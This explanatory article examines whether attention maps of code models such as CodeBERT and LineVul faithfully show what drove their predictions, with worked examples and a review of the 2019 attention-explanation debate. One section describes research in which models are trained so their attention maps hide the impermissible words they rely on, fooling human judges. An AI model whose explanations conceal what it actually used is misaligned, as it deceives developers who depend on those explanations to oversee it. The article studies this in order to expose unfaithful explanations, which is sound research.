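# Attention maps as explanations of neural code models, and justifications that developers can check

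## What does an attention map of a code model show?

An attention map of a code model shows program text with some words or lines coloured more strongly than others. The colours represent attention weights, which are numbers inside the neural network. People commonly read the map as an explanation of the network's output, assuming that only the strongly coloured parts mattered. Researchers have disputed that reading since 2019, first for models of ordinary language and then for models of code.

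A code model is a neural network that takes code, or a request for code, and outputs a label, a description or more code. Vulnerability detection models label a function as having a security flaw or not. Defect prediction models predict whether a file or a change is likely to contain any kind of bug. Method naming models generate a name for a function from its body. Code search models find the function that answers a question in English, code summarisation models describe a function in an English sentence, and code generation models write a program from a request.

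A label alone is of limited use to a developer, who still has to find the flaw in a 200-line function marked "vulnerable". *A Systematic Literature Review on Explainability for Machine/Deep Learning-based Software Engineering Research* (Cao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) covers 108 papers on this problem. They span 23 tasks, of which defect prediction (19 papers) and vulnerability detection (14) are the most popular. Attention is one of the five main approaches identified in the review. It is attractive because the model already computes the weights, and drawing them takes almost no extra work.

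### A function to keep in mind

Here is a short C function, invented for illustration, as are all the scores and weights attached to it below.

```c
1  void greet(const char *name)
2  {
3      char buf[32];
4      if (strlen(name) > 64)
5          return;
6      strcpy(buf, name);
7      log_info("name: %s", buf);
8  }
```

The function copies a name into `buf`, which has room for 32 bytes. `strcpy` copies characters until it reaches the zero byte that ends the string, without checking the size of the destination. The length check on line 4 rejects only names longer than 64 characters, so a name of 32 to 64 characters passes and is written past the end of `buf`, a classic security flaw called a buffer overflow. Most people would point to line 6, but the mistake is arguably the number on line 4. Changing 64 to 31 would make the function safe. The logging call on line 7 plays no part in the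 flaw. Suppose a vulnerability detector gives this function a probability of 0.94 of being vulnerable.

### From text to weights

The model processes code as tokens rather than lines. A tokenizer cuts the text into these tokens, which may be words, symbols or parts of identifiers. In *LineVul*, Fu and Tantithamthavorn (2022) give the example of the function name `unPremulSkImageToPremul`, which becomes eight tokens: "un", "Prem", "ul", "Sk", "Image", "To", "Prem", "ul". Each token then gets a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position.

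Most of the experiments on attention in code used CodeBERT (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2020), a model trained on functions in six programming languages. It has 125 million parameters, far fewer than the models that developers use in 2026. Its tokenizer puts a special classification token in front of the input. When CodeBERT is used as a classifier, a small output layer predicts a label from that token's final vector, which represents the whole input.

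Self-attention carries information from token to token between the first vectors and the last. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) built the Transformer around self-attention, and nearly all current language models now use this design. They also wrote that, as a "side benefit", self-attention "could yield more interpretable models".

For each token, the model multiplies the token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query of one token, multiplied with the key of another, gives a score for how strongly the pair match. The value is the content that a token passes on. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d$ the length of a key, the whole step is

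$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^T$ contains a score for every pair of tokens. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing too large for training to work well. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights. It raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides the result by the sum of these results across the row, so every weight lies between 0 and 1 and each row sums to 1. Multiplying the weights by $V$ gives each token a new vector, a weighted sum of the value vectors.

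We can compute the row for `strcpy` using three tokens from line 6, `strcpy`, `buf` and `name`, with $d=4$ and value vectors of two numbers each (CodeBERT's heads use 64).

| Token | Query × key | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `buf` | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (0.1, 0) | (0.067, 0) |
| `name` | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.49) |
| `strcpy` | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (1, 1) | (0.09, 0.09) |

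The new vector for `strcpy` is the sum of the last column, about (0.157, 0.58). An attention map of this row would show `buf` as by far the brightest token. But `name` contributed a vector about seven times as long as the one from `buf`, because the value vector of `buf` is close to zero.

This also happens in a real model. In *Naturalness of Attention*, Saad and Sharma (2023) point out that a token in CodeBERT can have a high weight and contribute almost nothing. They ran 5,000 Java and 5,000 Python snippets through the model and compared the attention weights with the lengths of the weighted, transformed vectors. The special tokens that open and close the input received the highest average attention of any token type, yet contributed less than identifiers did. Their explanation is that each row of weights must sum to 1 even when nothing in the code is relevant to a head, so the spare weight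 goes to tokens that contribute little.

An attention weight is the share given to one token in a single mixing step. It doesn't show what information the token passed on, and later layers can amplify, reverse or discard the result.

### One input, 144 matrices

The table above shows one row of one attention matrix. A Transformer is a stack of layers, each of which runs several copies of self-attention, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own learned weights. CodeBERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, so a single input produces 144 attention matrices, each with a row and a column for every token. StarCoder, a larger code model, has 1,920 heads by the count in *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models* (2022). A developer wants one colour per line, and turning the matrices into those colours requires a series of choices, none of which is determined by the model.

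An attention map depends on which layer and heads it shows. *What Do They Capture?* (2022) contains two accurate pictures of CodeBERT's attention in layer 5 for the same Python snippet. One is a heatmap of the average over the heads, which shows blocks of neighbouring tokens. The other shows head 12 alone, with lines connecting "if", "exit_code", "not" and "None".

The choice of attention head also matters for finding bugs. *Do Language Models Learn Semantics of Code?* (2023) compared each head's most attended tokens with the location of the bug. Only a few heads overlapped with it relatively well, up to 40% on one dataset and 50% on another. A map from one of those heads looks insightful, but the effect fades when attention is averaged over all heads.

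There is also no settled way to merge attention heads into one map. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, note that averaging over heads and taking the maximum can lead to very different explanations. If eleven heads ignore `strcpy` and one gives it nearly all its weight, the map highlights the token strongly under the maximum but only faintly under the average.

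Then comes direction. Each row of a matrix holds the attention that one token *gives*, and each column holds what one token *receives*. Here is the full matrix for the three tokens, with two more invented rows:

| | to `strcpy` | to `buf` | to `name` | Total given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from `strcpy` | 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 1 |
| from `buf` | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 1 |
| from `name` | 0.100 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 1 |
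| Total received | 0.390 | 1.765 | 0.845 | 3 |

The softmax makes the attention each token gives total 1, so tokens can be ranked by the total they receive but not by the total they give. Here, `buf` receives the most. For a classifier, one can also keep only the classification token's row, which shows how much attention each code token receives from it. Lopardo and colleagues study this version because the classifier's output depends on that token.

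Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022), in *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, counted the options. One can average the heads, multiply them, or pick a single one, and do the same with the layers. The resulting matrix then yields scores in four ways: the attention that the classification token gives to each token, the attention it gets from each token, the average of each column, or the maximum of each column. With $H$ heads per layer and $M$ layers this makes

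$$(2+H)\times(2+M)\times 4$$

possible maps. For a model of CodeBERT's shape that is $14\times14\times4=784$ for one input. Mylonas and colleagues worked on ordinary text and set out to learn which recipe was best. The answer was inconclusive, so they built a method that tries all the combinations on each input and keeps whichever does best on a test of faithfulness. The winning recipe can differ from one input to the next.

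Developers think in lines, so anyone making an attention map of code also has to choose how to combine token scores into line scores. Adding up the scores in each line favours long lines, while averaging them favours short ones.

A map computed from the ordinary attention weights cannot show whether a token pushed the prediction towards a label or away from it. As Lopardo and colleagues stress, the weights are never negative, so evidence for a label and evidence against it get the same colour. In `greet`, a model might treat `strcpy` as a sign of danger and the call to `strlen` as a sign of care, but both would be bright on the map.

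### LineVul: the map as a tool

LineVul is an early and influential attempt to put such a map in front of developers. Fu and Tantithamthavorn started from CodeBERT and trained it further to label C and C++ functions as vulnerable or clean. Their dataset held 188,636 functions from 348 open-source projects, of which 5.7% were vulnerable. The training labels covered whole functions, so nothing taught the model to point to a line. The line scores come entirely from attention, in a procedure that runs once the model has flagged a function:

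1. Take the 12 attention matrices of the first layer.
2. For each token, add up the attention it receives from all tokens in all 12 heads.
3. Set the scores of the special tokens to zero.
4. Cut the token list at the line breaks and add up the scores within each line.
5. Sort the lines from the highest score to the lowest.

The developer then reads from the top. Fu and Tantithamthavorn reasoned that the tokens that contributed most to the prediction are likely to be the vulnerable ones. This approach assumes that attention measures contribution. They reported that the top ten lines included a flawed one for 65% of the vulnerable functions that the model caught, and they recommended that other researchers use attention to make such models explainable. Monash University's publicity piece *Unglitching the system* went further, quoting Tantithamthavorn on locating vulnerabilities "down to the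 exact line of code".

Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025) say in *Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* that LineVul uses the first layer. The LineVul paper refers to scores from each of the 12 encoder blocks, as if the tool summed all the layers. A team that rebuilt the tool from that description would get a different ranking.

The first layer is also an odd place to look for reasons, because its queries and keys are computed from each token and its position, before any information has moved between tokens. Changing 64 to 31 in `greet` removes the flaw, but in the first layer it can change the raw scores only for pairs that include that number. The other attention weights change only through the rescaling that makes each row sum to 1, so LineVul's ranking could hardly differ much between the flawed and safe versions. The procedure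 also sums over tokens, so line 7, with its quotation marks and format string, starts ahead of line 6 merely because it is longer.

*If LLMs Would Just Look* (2024) extended the summing of attention by line from small models to large language models, with a method called LOVA. The journal version, *Attention Is All You Need for LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Localization* (Li, Li and colleagues), appeared in September 2026. The preprint makes a more modest claim for the sums, though, calling them a "coarse heuristic" that ranks lines by suspicion but does not locate the flaw. A separate network, trained on examples with known vulnerable lines, makes the final decision from the attention patterns.

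### Faithful, plausible, stable

An attention map can be a good explanation in several independent ways. An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly shows what the model's output depended on. It is *plausible* if it looks reasonable to a person, whether or not it is faithful. It is *stable* if it changes little when someone reruns the method or changes details that should not matter, such as variable names or spacing.

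Suppose the map for `greet` strongly highlights line 6. This looks plausible to a C programmer because the line calls `strcpy`, which is known to be unsafe. But replacing line 6 with a safe copy only lowers the detector's predicted probability of a vulnerability from 0.94 to 0.93. Restoring line 6 and deleting the logging call instead lowers it to 0.20. The map was plausible but not faithful, since the model depended on the logging call. Perhaps most of the functions with `log_info` in its training data happened to be vulnerable.

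For the same model, a map with line 7 in red would have been faithful but very implausible. It would also have been the more useful of the two maps, because it would have shown that the detector had learned a bad rule and that its warning deserved little trust, even though the function does contain a flaw. However, a developer would probably dismiss such a map as a glitch.

Pintore and colleagues show a real function whose flaw is a `strcpy` on line 14. A CodeBERT detector correctly classifies the function as vulnerable, but its first-layer attention map highlights other lines, including a `memcpy` on line 18. In the detector's training data, `memcpy` occurs 766 times among the vulnerable functions, while `strcpy` appears in only 36 of them. Pintore and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to associate `memcpy` with vulnerability. They may well be right, but the map and the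 counts do not establish this. Testing it would require removing the `memcpy` and checking whether the prediction changes.

Stability is the easiest of these properties to obtain. A map that always highlights line 1 is perfectly stable but useless to a developer. If renaming `buf` to `dest` changes the detector's prediction, a faithful map should change too. Instability is worrying when the prediction stays at 0.94 but the highlighting changes. Switching from the first layer to the last can cause this without any edit to the code, and the choice of layer should not matter either unless there is a reason to prefer one.

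A developer looking at an attention map can judge only whether it is plausible. Checking whether it is faithful or stable requires running the model again.

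## Does a high attention weight mean that a token drove the prediction?

A token with a high attention weight usually matters more to a prediction than a token picked at random. But the weight does not show how much the token matters, or whether a token with a lower weight matters more. Researchers reached this conclusion through a long debate about text classifiers, much of which was about what they meant by a faithful explanation.

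### A definition that can be tested

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define faithfulness precisely enough to test it. They treat an explanation as a list of relevance scores, one for each part of the input. The scores are faithful with respect to a particular model, a family of interventions (such as masking single tokens) and a tolerance $\xi$ if they meet two conditions:

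- **Agreement.** The scores predict what the interventions do to the output. Let $\hat{\Delta}\ell$ be the change in the model's raw score for a label that the explanation implies before anyone runs the altered input, and $\Delta\ell$ the change that then occurs. Agreement requires $|\Delta\ell-\hat{\Delta}\ell|\le\xi$.
- **Validity.** The interventions are of a kind that the model met in training, or that its training explicitly prepared it for.

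Validity matters because a model produces an output even for strange input. If a vulnerability detector has never processed a function with a gap in place of `strcpy`, its output may change because of the gap and not because `strcpy` is missing. Deleting all of line 7 in `greet` is probably a fairer test than deleting only the token `strcpy`, because it leaves ordinary C code instead of code that doesn't compile.

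Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which trained its own language model by masking tokens, so the definition favours their product. It is still a good definition, and it shows that an attention map lacks a rule connecting weights to outputs. Without such a rule, we can't predict anything from a weight of 0.7. The most modest rule is that removing a token with a higher weight changes the output more.

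### Three tokens, three measures

Suppose a classifier scores code by taking a weighted average of the values of three tokens, A, B and C, and labels the code "vulnerable" if the score is above zero. Each token's "value" below is the score the code would get if that token had all the weight.

| Token | Weight | Value | Contribution (weight × value) | Output without the token | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
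| A | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 1.67 | +1.17 |
| B | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | −0.125 | −0.625 |
| C | 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 | 0.67 | +0.17 |

The output is 0 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. A has the largest weight but adds nothing to the output, while B contributes the most. Yet removing A more than triples the output, because the remaining weights must again sum to 1, so B's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.67 and C's from 0.1 to 0.33.

The measures disagree because they answer different questions. The weight is a token's share in the average. The contribution is what that share adds while all the other weights stay fixed. Removal also hands the token's share to the others. For a token with weight $w$ and value $v$ in an average with output $y$, removal changes the output by

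$$\frac{w}{1-w}\,(y-v)$$

A token with a value of zero still affects the average. Token A has a large weight, so it pulls the average strongly towards zero.

Removing A changes the output most, but it makes the code look even more "vulnerable", so A was holding the score down. Removing B takes the output below zero and flips the label. B is therefore the reason for the label, but an attention map would show A as the reason.

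Tokens like A, called attention sinks, are common in real models. CodeBERT's special tokens are one example. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of the heads of LLaMA and other widely used language models. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes such a token as a gate. If the sink's value is close to zero, the head's output is the average over the other tokens, multiplied by one minus the sink's weight. In the example with A, that is 1.67 × 0.3 = 0.5.

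Some apparently empty tokens with high attention do affect the output, though. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) covers models that process images along with text. In most of the models with sinks, the sinks took 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the output's size. In Gemma 4, however, the sinks had values of ordinary size, and subtracting their contribution substantially changed the output's direction.

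### Jain and Wallace: other measures, other weights

The dispute began with models simpler than CodeBERT. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mostly used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and an output layer turns the average into a label. Each text has only one row of attention weights, so researchers don't have to choose which layer or head to examine.

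Jain and Wallace reasoned that faithful attention weights should rank words in roughly the same order as other measures of importance. They compared the weights with gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word's input, and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one word is deleted. The table shows the average rank correlation (Kendall's τ, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation) for the two classes in each of four datasets.

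| Dataset | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences (SST) | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.34, 0.33 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.30, 0.31 |
| Baseball or hockey (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.05, 0.14 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 | 0.44, 0.38 |

The averaging encoder processes each word separately, so each vector holds information about only one word. A BiLSTM mixes information across words before the attention layer, so the weight at one position applies to a vector that may hold information from the entire text. Jain and Wallace suspected that this mixing causes the low correlations. If they are right, a 12-layer Transformer should have the same problem, since its tokens exchange information in every layer.

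Gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention. Jain and Wallace used this result to answer a possible objection, that most words in a review are irrelevant and their ranking by importance is just noise. They argued that the same noise should also have spoiled the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores. Jain and Wallace left open the possibility that the measures agree on the top few words, which matters to anyone who reads only the brightest lines of a map.

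Jain and Wallace also argued that a different set of weights should produce a different prediction, but often it didn't. For one negative film review, the original weights highlight "waste", but other weights that highlight "was" give the same output, 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights changed that output by a median of 0.006. They then searched systematically for weights as different as possible from the original ones that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. In many cases, the new weights barely overlapped with the old. In the positive diabetes cases, however, moving attention away from the original words did change the prediction. They conjectured that a few indicative words determine the label in those cases.

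### Wiegreffe and Pinter: which alternatives count?

The three-token example shows why such a search succeeds so easily. Weights of 0.10, 0.35 and 0.55 also give an output of exactly 0.5, although C now has the largest weight. The weights only have to produce one number, so many combinations work. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, as *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) points out, so finding alternative weights for a single review is unsurprising.

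Wiegreffe and Pinter objected mainly that no model had produced these alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights by hand, one text at a time, whereas an attention layer computes them with parameters trained alongside the rest of the network. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation doesn't have to be the only possible one, but they found the correlation results convincing.

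They proposed four tests of their own, using the same kind of BiLSTM:

1. **Uniform weights.** They forced the model to give every word the same weight. On the diabetes task the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is at best 1, fell from 0.775 to 0.706. On 20 Newsgroups it only fell from 0.942 to 0.934, and on a news classification task from 0.964 to 0.960. If a model performs as well without learned attention, they argued, its weights are a poor test of whether attention explains anything.
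2. **Random seeds.** They trained the model eight times from different random starting points. The weights for film review sentences hardly changed. For negative diabetes cases they varied a lot, which makes the extreme alternatives found by Jain and Wallace less remarkable.
3. **Frozen weights.** They gave the BiLSTM's weights to a simpler network that processes each word on its own. On IMDB this network reached an F1 score of 0.905, compared with 0.888 when it learned its own weights and 0.863 with uniform ones.
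4. **A trained adversary.** They trained a second model to imitate the first model's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible, with one set of parameters for all texts.

The adversary partly succeeded. On IMDB it matched the original's F1 of 0.906, and its predictions differed by only 0.014 on average, while its attention diverged by 0.405 out of a maximum of 0.69. Pushing the attention further apart reduced accuracy more than the text-by-text search had suggested. The simpler network also performed poorly with the adversary's weights, reaching an F1 of only 0.700.

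The uniform-weights test rules out the most striking row of the correlation table, because 20 Newsgroups hardly needs attention, but it does not affect the other rows. After the reply, the hand-made alternatives no longer count as evidence about real models. The trained adversary still supports a weaker version of the claim, that two models can make nearly the same predictions with clearly different maps. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that this should give pause to anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation".

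I would put less weight on the frozen-weights test than they did.

The BiLSTM's attention weights evidently contain information about which words predict the label in this data, and another network can use that information. This doesn't show that the BiLSTM itself relied on those words. Wiegreffe and Pinter describe the information as independent of the model, whereas faithfulness concerns a particular model.

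### Serrano and Smith: removing what the weights point to

A more direct test is to remove the items with the highest weights. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set weights in the last attention layer to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and ran the output layer again. This operation changed the example's value from 0.5 to 1.67. They rescaled because the averaged vector would otherwise shrink in a way that never occurred in training, which could make the test invalid.

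Their classifiers sorted reviews and questions into five or ten classes. In one group of models, the last layer assigned weights to whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per text. Removing the sentence with the highest weight generally changed the output more than removing a random one. When only one of the two removals flipped the decision, it was usually the removal of the highest-weighted sentence. But in 84% to 90% of the texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal flipped the decision. Redundancy is probably part of the reason, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

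Serrano and Smith then removed items in order of attention weight until the decision changed. If the weights rank importance well, this should take few removals. Ordering the items by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight often took fewer. In every model that mixed information across words before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which fits Jain and Wallace's suspicion.

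These results don't depend on hand-made alternative explanations, so Wiegreffe and Pinter's main objection does not apply to them. They also support the view that attention weights are a noisy indicator of importance, which is a more moderate conclusion than "attention is not explanation". Serrano and Smith did not test self-attention or multiple heads, so the figures do not apply directly to CodeBERT.

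### Pruthi and colleagues: a model trained to hide what it uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models whose own weights are misleading. They chose a set of "impermissible" words for each task and added a penalty to the training objective:

$$-\lambda\log(1-\text{attention on the impermissible words})$$

The penalty grows as these words receive more attention, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. One task was to tell physicians from surgeons in short biographies, using data selected so that gender was a useful clue. The table gives results for BERT, a Transformer of the same shape as CodeBERT, with attention averaged over the heads.

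| Task | Accuracy without the words | Accuracy, normal training | Attention on the words | Accuracy, with penalty | Attention on the words, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon | 95.0% | 97.2% | 13.9% | 97.2% | 0.01% |
| Gender of a biography's subject | 72.8% | 100% | 80.8% | 99.9% | under 0.001% |
| Sentiment, with an irrelevant sentence added | 50.4% | 90.8% | 59.0% | 90.9% | under 0.01% |

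In the sentiment task, the impermissible words were the entire review, and a model can do no better than chance without them. BERT still got 90.9% right while assigning almost no attention to the review.

In the BiLSTM, the information gets through because it moves to neighbouring words before the attention layer. When Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on gender pronouns to exactly zero after training, the model still identified over 99% of the genders correctly. A simpler model without such mixing fell to about 50% in the same test. That model had instead enlarged the vectors of the hidden words, which made up for their tiny weights. The same change is possible in the three-token example. Cutting B's weight to 0.02, raising its value to 30 and giving the spare weight to A leaves B's contribution at 0.6 and the output at 0.5, but B almost disappears from the map.

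Three graduate students judged maps from the BiLSTM version of the occupation model. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the ordinary maps and none when they saw the manipulated ones. They rated the manipulated maps almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones (2.67 against 3.00 out of 4). Three people are too few to estimate how often such maps would mislead other people.

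In this experiment, a trained model computes the misleading weights itself, so the objection to Jain and Wallace's substitute weights doesn't apply. The experiment shows that a map can hide a decisive token, but not that ordinary training often produces such maps. A developer with no reason to suspect the model's maker has more reason to worry about accidental errors than about deliberately misleading maps.

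### Evidence from newer language models

More recent experiments have tested models that generate text rather than classifiers. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased the attention on articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16% to 24%. Performance did not change in GPT-2 or a small LLaMA model, seemed to get worse in a larger LLaMA model, and showed mixed effects in OPT. The evidence is thin because they used only two random seeds for each LLaMA model and confirmed the increase in attention only over short distances. The intervention also fails the validity condition, because the models had not been trained with altered attention.

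In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) gave each attention head its own coefficient and fitted the coefficients to the measured effects of deleting random parts of the input. For new texts, the resulting combination of attention weights was about as reliable as methods that perform many deletions on every text, even where a plain average over the heads was quite inaccurate. Attention therefore does contain usable evidence about what a model relied on, as Wiegreffe and Pinter maintained, but deletions were needed to find out which heads to trust.

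### What the mathematics adds

Lopardo and colleagues replaced experiments with algebra. They studied a classifier with a single attention layer, in which the classification token's query sets the weights. With one head, its output is

$$f=\sum_t \alpha_t\,W_\ell v_t$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the weight of token $t$, $v_t$ its value vector, and $W_\ell$ the output layer that turns a vector into a score. The three-token example is this classifier with $W_\ell v_t$ equal to 0, 3 and −1.

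The gradient of the output with respect to a token's input vector $e_t$ is

$$\nabla_{e_t}f=\alpha_t W_v^{\top}W_\ell^{\top}+\frac{\alpha_t}{\sqrt{d}}\,W_\ell\Big(v_t-\sum_s\alpha_s v_s\Big)W_k^{\top}q$$

where $W_v$ and $W_k$ are the matrices that produce values and keys, $q$ is the classification token's query, and $d$ is the length of a key. A small change to a token has two effects. It alters the value that the token passes on (the term before the plus sign), and it alters the token's key, which draws attention towards the token or away from it (the term after). The bracket compares the token's value with the weighted average. For A the comparison gives 0 − 0.5, so drawing more attention to A lowers the output.

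Both terms contain $\alpha_t$, which helps explain why gradients and attention correlate well in very simple models. But both also contain $W_\ell$, which can reverse or cancel a token's effect and is left out of an attention map.

Lopardo and colleagues did the same for LIME, a method that replaces random sets of words with a placeholder and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. For long texts, the coefficient of a word at position $t$ is approximately

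$$\beta\approx\tfrac{3}{2}\,W_\ell\left(\alpha_t v_t-\alpha_{h,t}v_{h,t}\right)$$

where $h$ marks the placeholder. LIME therefore compares a word's contribution with the placeholder's. If the placeholder contributes nothing, B gets the largest coefficient, C a small negative one and A zero. The jump to 1.67 does not appear, because the placeholder stays in the text and takes up a share of the attention. If the placeholder does contribute something, even A gets a nonzero coefficient.

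Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME capture more useful information than attention weights alone. The formulas for their classifier support this, because both methods take the output layer into account. This doesn't show that either method is faithful in the sense used by Madsen and colleagues. The LIME coefficient depends on a placeholder that may never have appeared in the classifier's training data.

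The classifier is also much simpler than a working Transformer, with one layer, no skip connections (which carry a token's vector past the attention step unchanged) and no further nonlinear layers. CodeBERT has 12 layers, each with both, so by the last layer the vector at the position of `strcpy` no longer represents `strcpy` alone. The LIME result also assumes that all tokens are distinct. It held up well in tests on reviews with some repeated words, but Lopardo and colleagues expect it to fail when many tokens are identical. Code is full of repeated brackets, semicolons and variable names, and `name` appears five times in `greet`.

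### Scaling the weights by what they carry

An obvious fix is to colour tokens by the vector lengths that Saad and Sharma computed for CodeBERT. These scaled weights are $\|\alpha f(x)\|$, where $\alpha$ is the plain weight and $f(x)$ is the token's vector after the value matrix and the head's output matrix have transformed it. In the three-token example, the scaled weights are 0 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.1 for C, so B now ranks first and the empty token gets no colour. The scaling would also expose the enlarged vectors in the experiment by Pruthi and colleagues, because a tiny weight times a very long vector still gives 0.6.

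Saad and Sharma tested whether scaled weights reflect the structure of code better than plain weights do. They counted how many high-scoring token pairs share a parent in the syntax tree, the hierarchy of statements and expressions that a compiler builds from a program. For Python, the best head in layer 2 reached 83.4% agreement with the tree using scaled weights and 54.8% using plain ones. The figures were 76.7% and 38.8% in layer 4, and 48.1% and 37.4% in layer 12. Plain weights did slightly better in a few layers, such as layer 3 (34% against 27.9%).

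Scaling by size doesn't account for direction, so C's scaled weight is positive even though C counts against the label. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) account for direction by measuring how far each token's weighted vector points in the direction of the layer's output. In the example, the shares are 0 for A, 1.2 for B and −0.2 for C, which sum to 1. They tested the measures on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by setting the vectors of high-scoring or low-scoring tokens to zero. Plain weights were the worst at identifying important tokens, scaling by size helped, and adding direction helped further. In their main comparison, they did not zero the vectors of attention sinks.

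For CodeBERT, scaling only stops a map from highlighting tokens that pass on almost nothing. It does not restore the sign, account for the way A dilutes the other tokens, or trace information that has already moved to another position. Agreement with a syntax tree also does not show that a scaled map is faithful, and Saad and Sharma did not test whether the scaled weights predict how an output changes when the code is edited. A scaled map of `greet` could match the syntax perfectly and still highlight line 6 while the detector relies on line 7.

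## Do attention maps find the tokens that code models use?

Deleting the logging call in `greet` showed that the detector relied on it. Researchers have been deleting parts of programs this way since at least 2019, sometimes to test whether attention weights work as explanations, but more often to reduce the computation that models need. They found that code with high attention usually matters more than code picked at random. But most of their experiments reveal little about the attention map of a single function, which is what a developer looks at.

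### Deleting statements from sorting programs

The most direct evidence in favour of attention comes from a small experiment in *AutoFocus* (Bui, Yu and Jiang, 2019). They trained a graph neural network, which passes information along the links of a program's syntax tree, to recognise which of ten sorting algorithms a Java program implements. The network classified 85% of 200 test programs correctly. Just before choosing a label, it averages the vectors for all parts of the program, weighting each by its attention weight. Because its only attention layer is at the very end, the network is more like the BiLSTM text classifiers than like CodeBERT.

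Bui and colleagues added up the attention weights within each statement, deleted statements one at a time, and recorded how the network's confidence in the correct algorithm changed. For each program they computed the Pearson correlation between attention and the change in confidence, which is 1 if the two rise together in a straight line. The correlation averaged 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.26. A correlation of 0.65 means that attention accounts for about 42% of the variation in the effect of deletion (0.65 squared). For a program one standard deviation below the average, it accounts for about 15%.

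Statement size probably explains part of this. The outer loop of a bubble sort contains nearly the whole algorithm. Its attention score is a sum over its parts, and deleting it also deletes everything nested inside, so both the score and the effect of deletion tend to be large regardless of what the attention layer has learned. Bui and colleagues did not check whether counting the tokens in each statement would have done as well.

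The sign of the effect is also unclear. They define the change as the new confidence minus the old, so it is negative when deleting a statement lowers the network's confidence in the right answer. By this definition, a positive correlation would mean that deleting the highlighted statements raised that confidence. Presumably they reversed the sign or used the size of the change, but the paper mentions neither.

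### When the output copies the input

*Explainable AI for Software Engineering*, a master's thesis by Haji Mohammadkhani (2023), pairs CodeBERT, which can't write text by itself, with a six-layer decoder, a second network that generates the output one token at a time. For each new token, the decoder computes attention weights over the input code. The thesis also covers GraphCodeBERT, a similar model whose training included the flow of values between variables. The models' tasks were translating Java to C#, fixing bugs in Java, and describing a function in English.

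Haji Mohammadkhani reasoned that if a model writes `clone` and the input contains `clone`, the decoder should attend strongly to that input token. The table shows how often this happened in the decoder's last three layers.

| Task | Output tokens that also occur in the input | Matching input token among the three with most attention |
|---|---|---|
| Java to C# | 53–71% | over 80% |
| Bug fixing | 95–100% | almost 70% |
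| Describing a function | 30–41% | 20–30% |

These figures are far above chance. The functions in the translation test had about 37 tokens on average, so three tokens picked at random would include a particular one only 8% of the time. But tokens often repeat in code, which makes a chance hit more likely because any matching token counts. When a model outputs `name` while translating `greet`, any of five tokens would count as a hit.

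The thesis concludes that attention is a suitable method for explaining these models, but concedes that it "can not claim causality". That concession matters more than the conclusion, because nobody deleted a token to see whether the output changed. Copying is also the easiest case for attention. A model that repaired `greet` would copy nearly everything and replace 64 with 31. The check would skip 31, the only token that needs explaining, because it does not occur in the input.

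The paper version, *Explaining Transformer-based Code Models* (Haji Mohammadkhani, Tantithamthavorn and Hemmati, 2022), omits the check, calls attention "a reasonable XAI method" (XAI stands for explainable AI), and uses it to infer what the models have learned. After adjusting for how common each type of token is, method names got 39% to 54% of the attention when the models described functions, but only 21% to 23% in translation. Names of all kinds dominated in descriptions, while structural tokens such as types and method calls dominated in translation. Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues had predicted this pattern, because a description depends on names and a translation on structure, and they took the match as a sign that the models had learned the right things. The match makes the maps plausible, but a model that attended to names without using them would have passed the same test.

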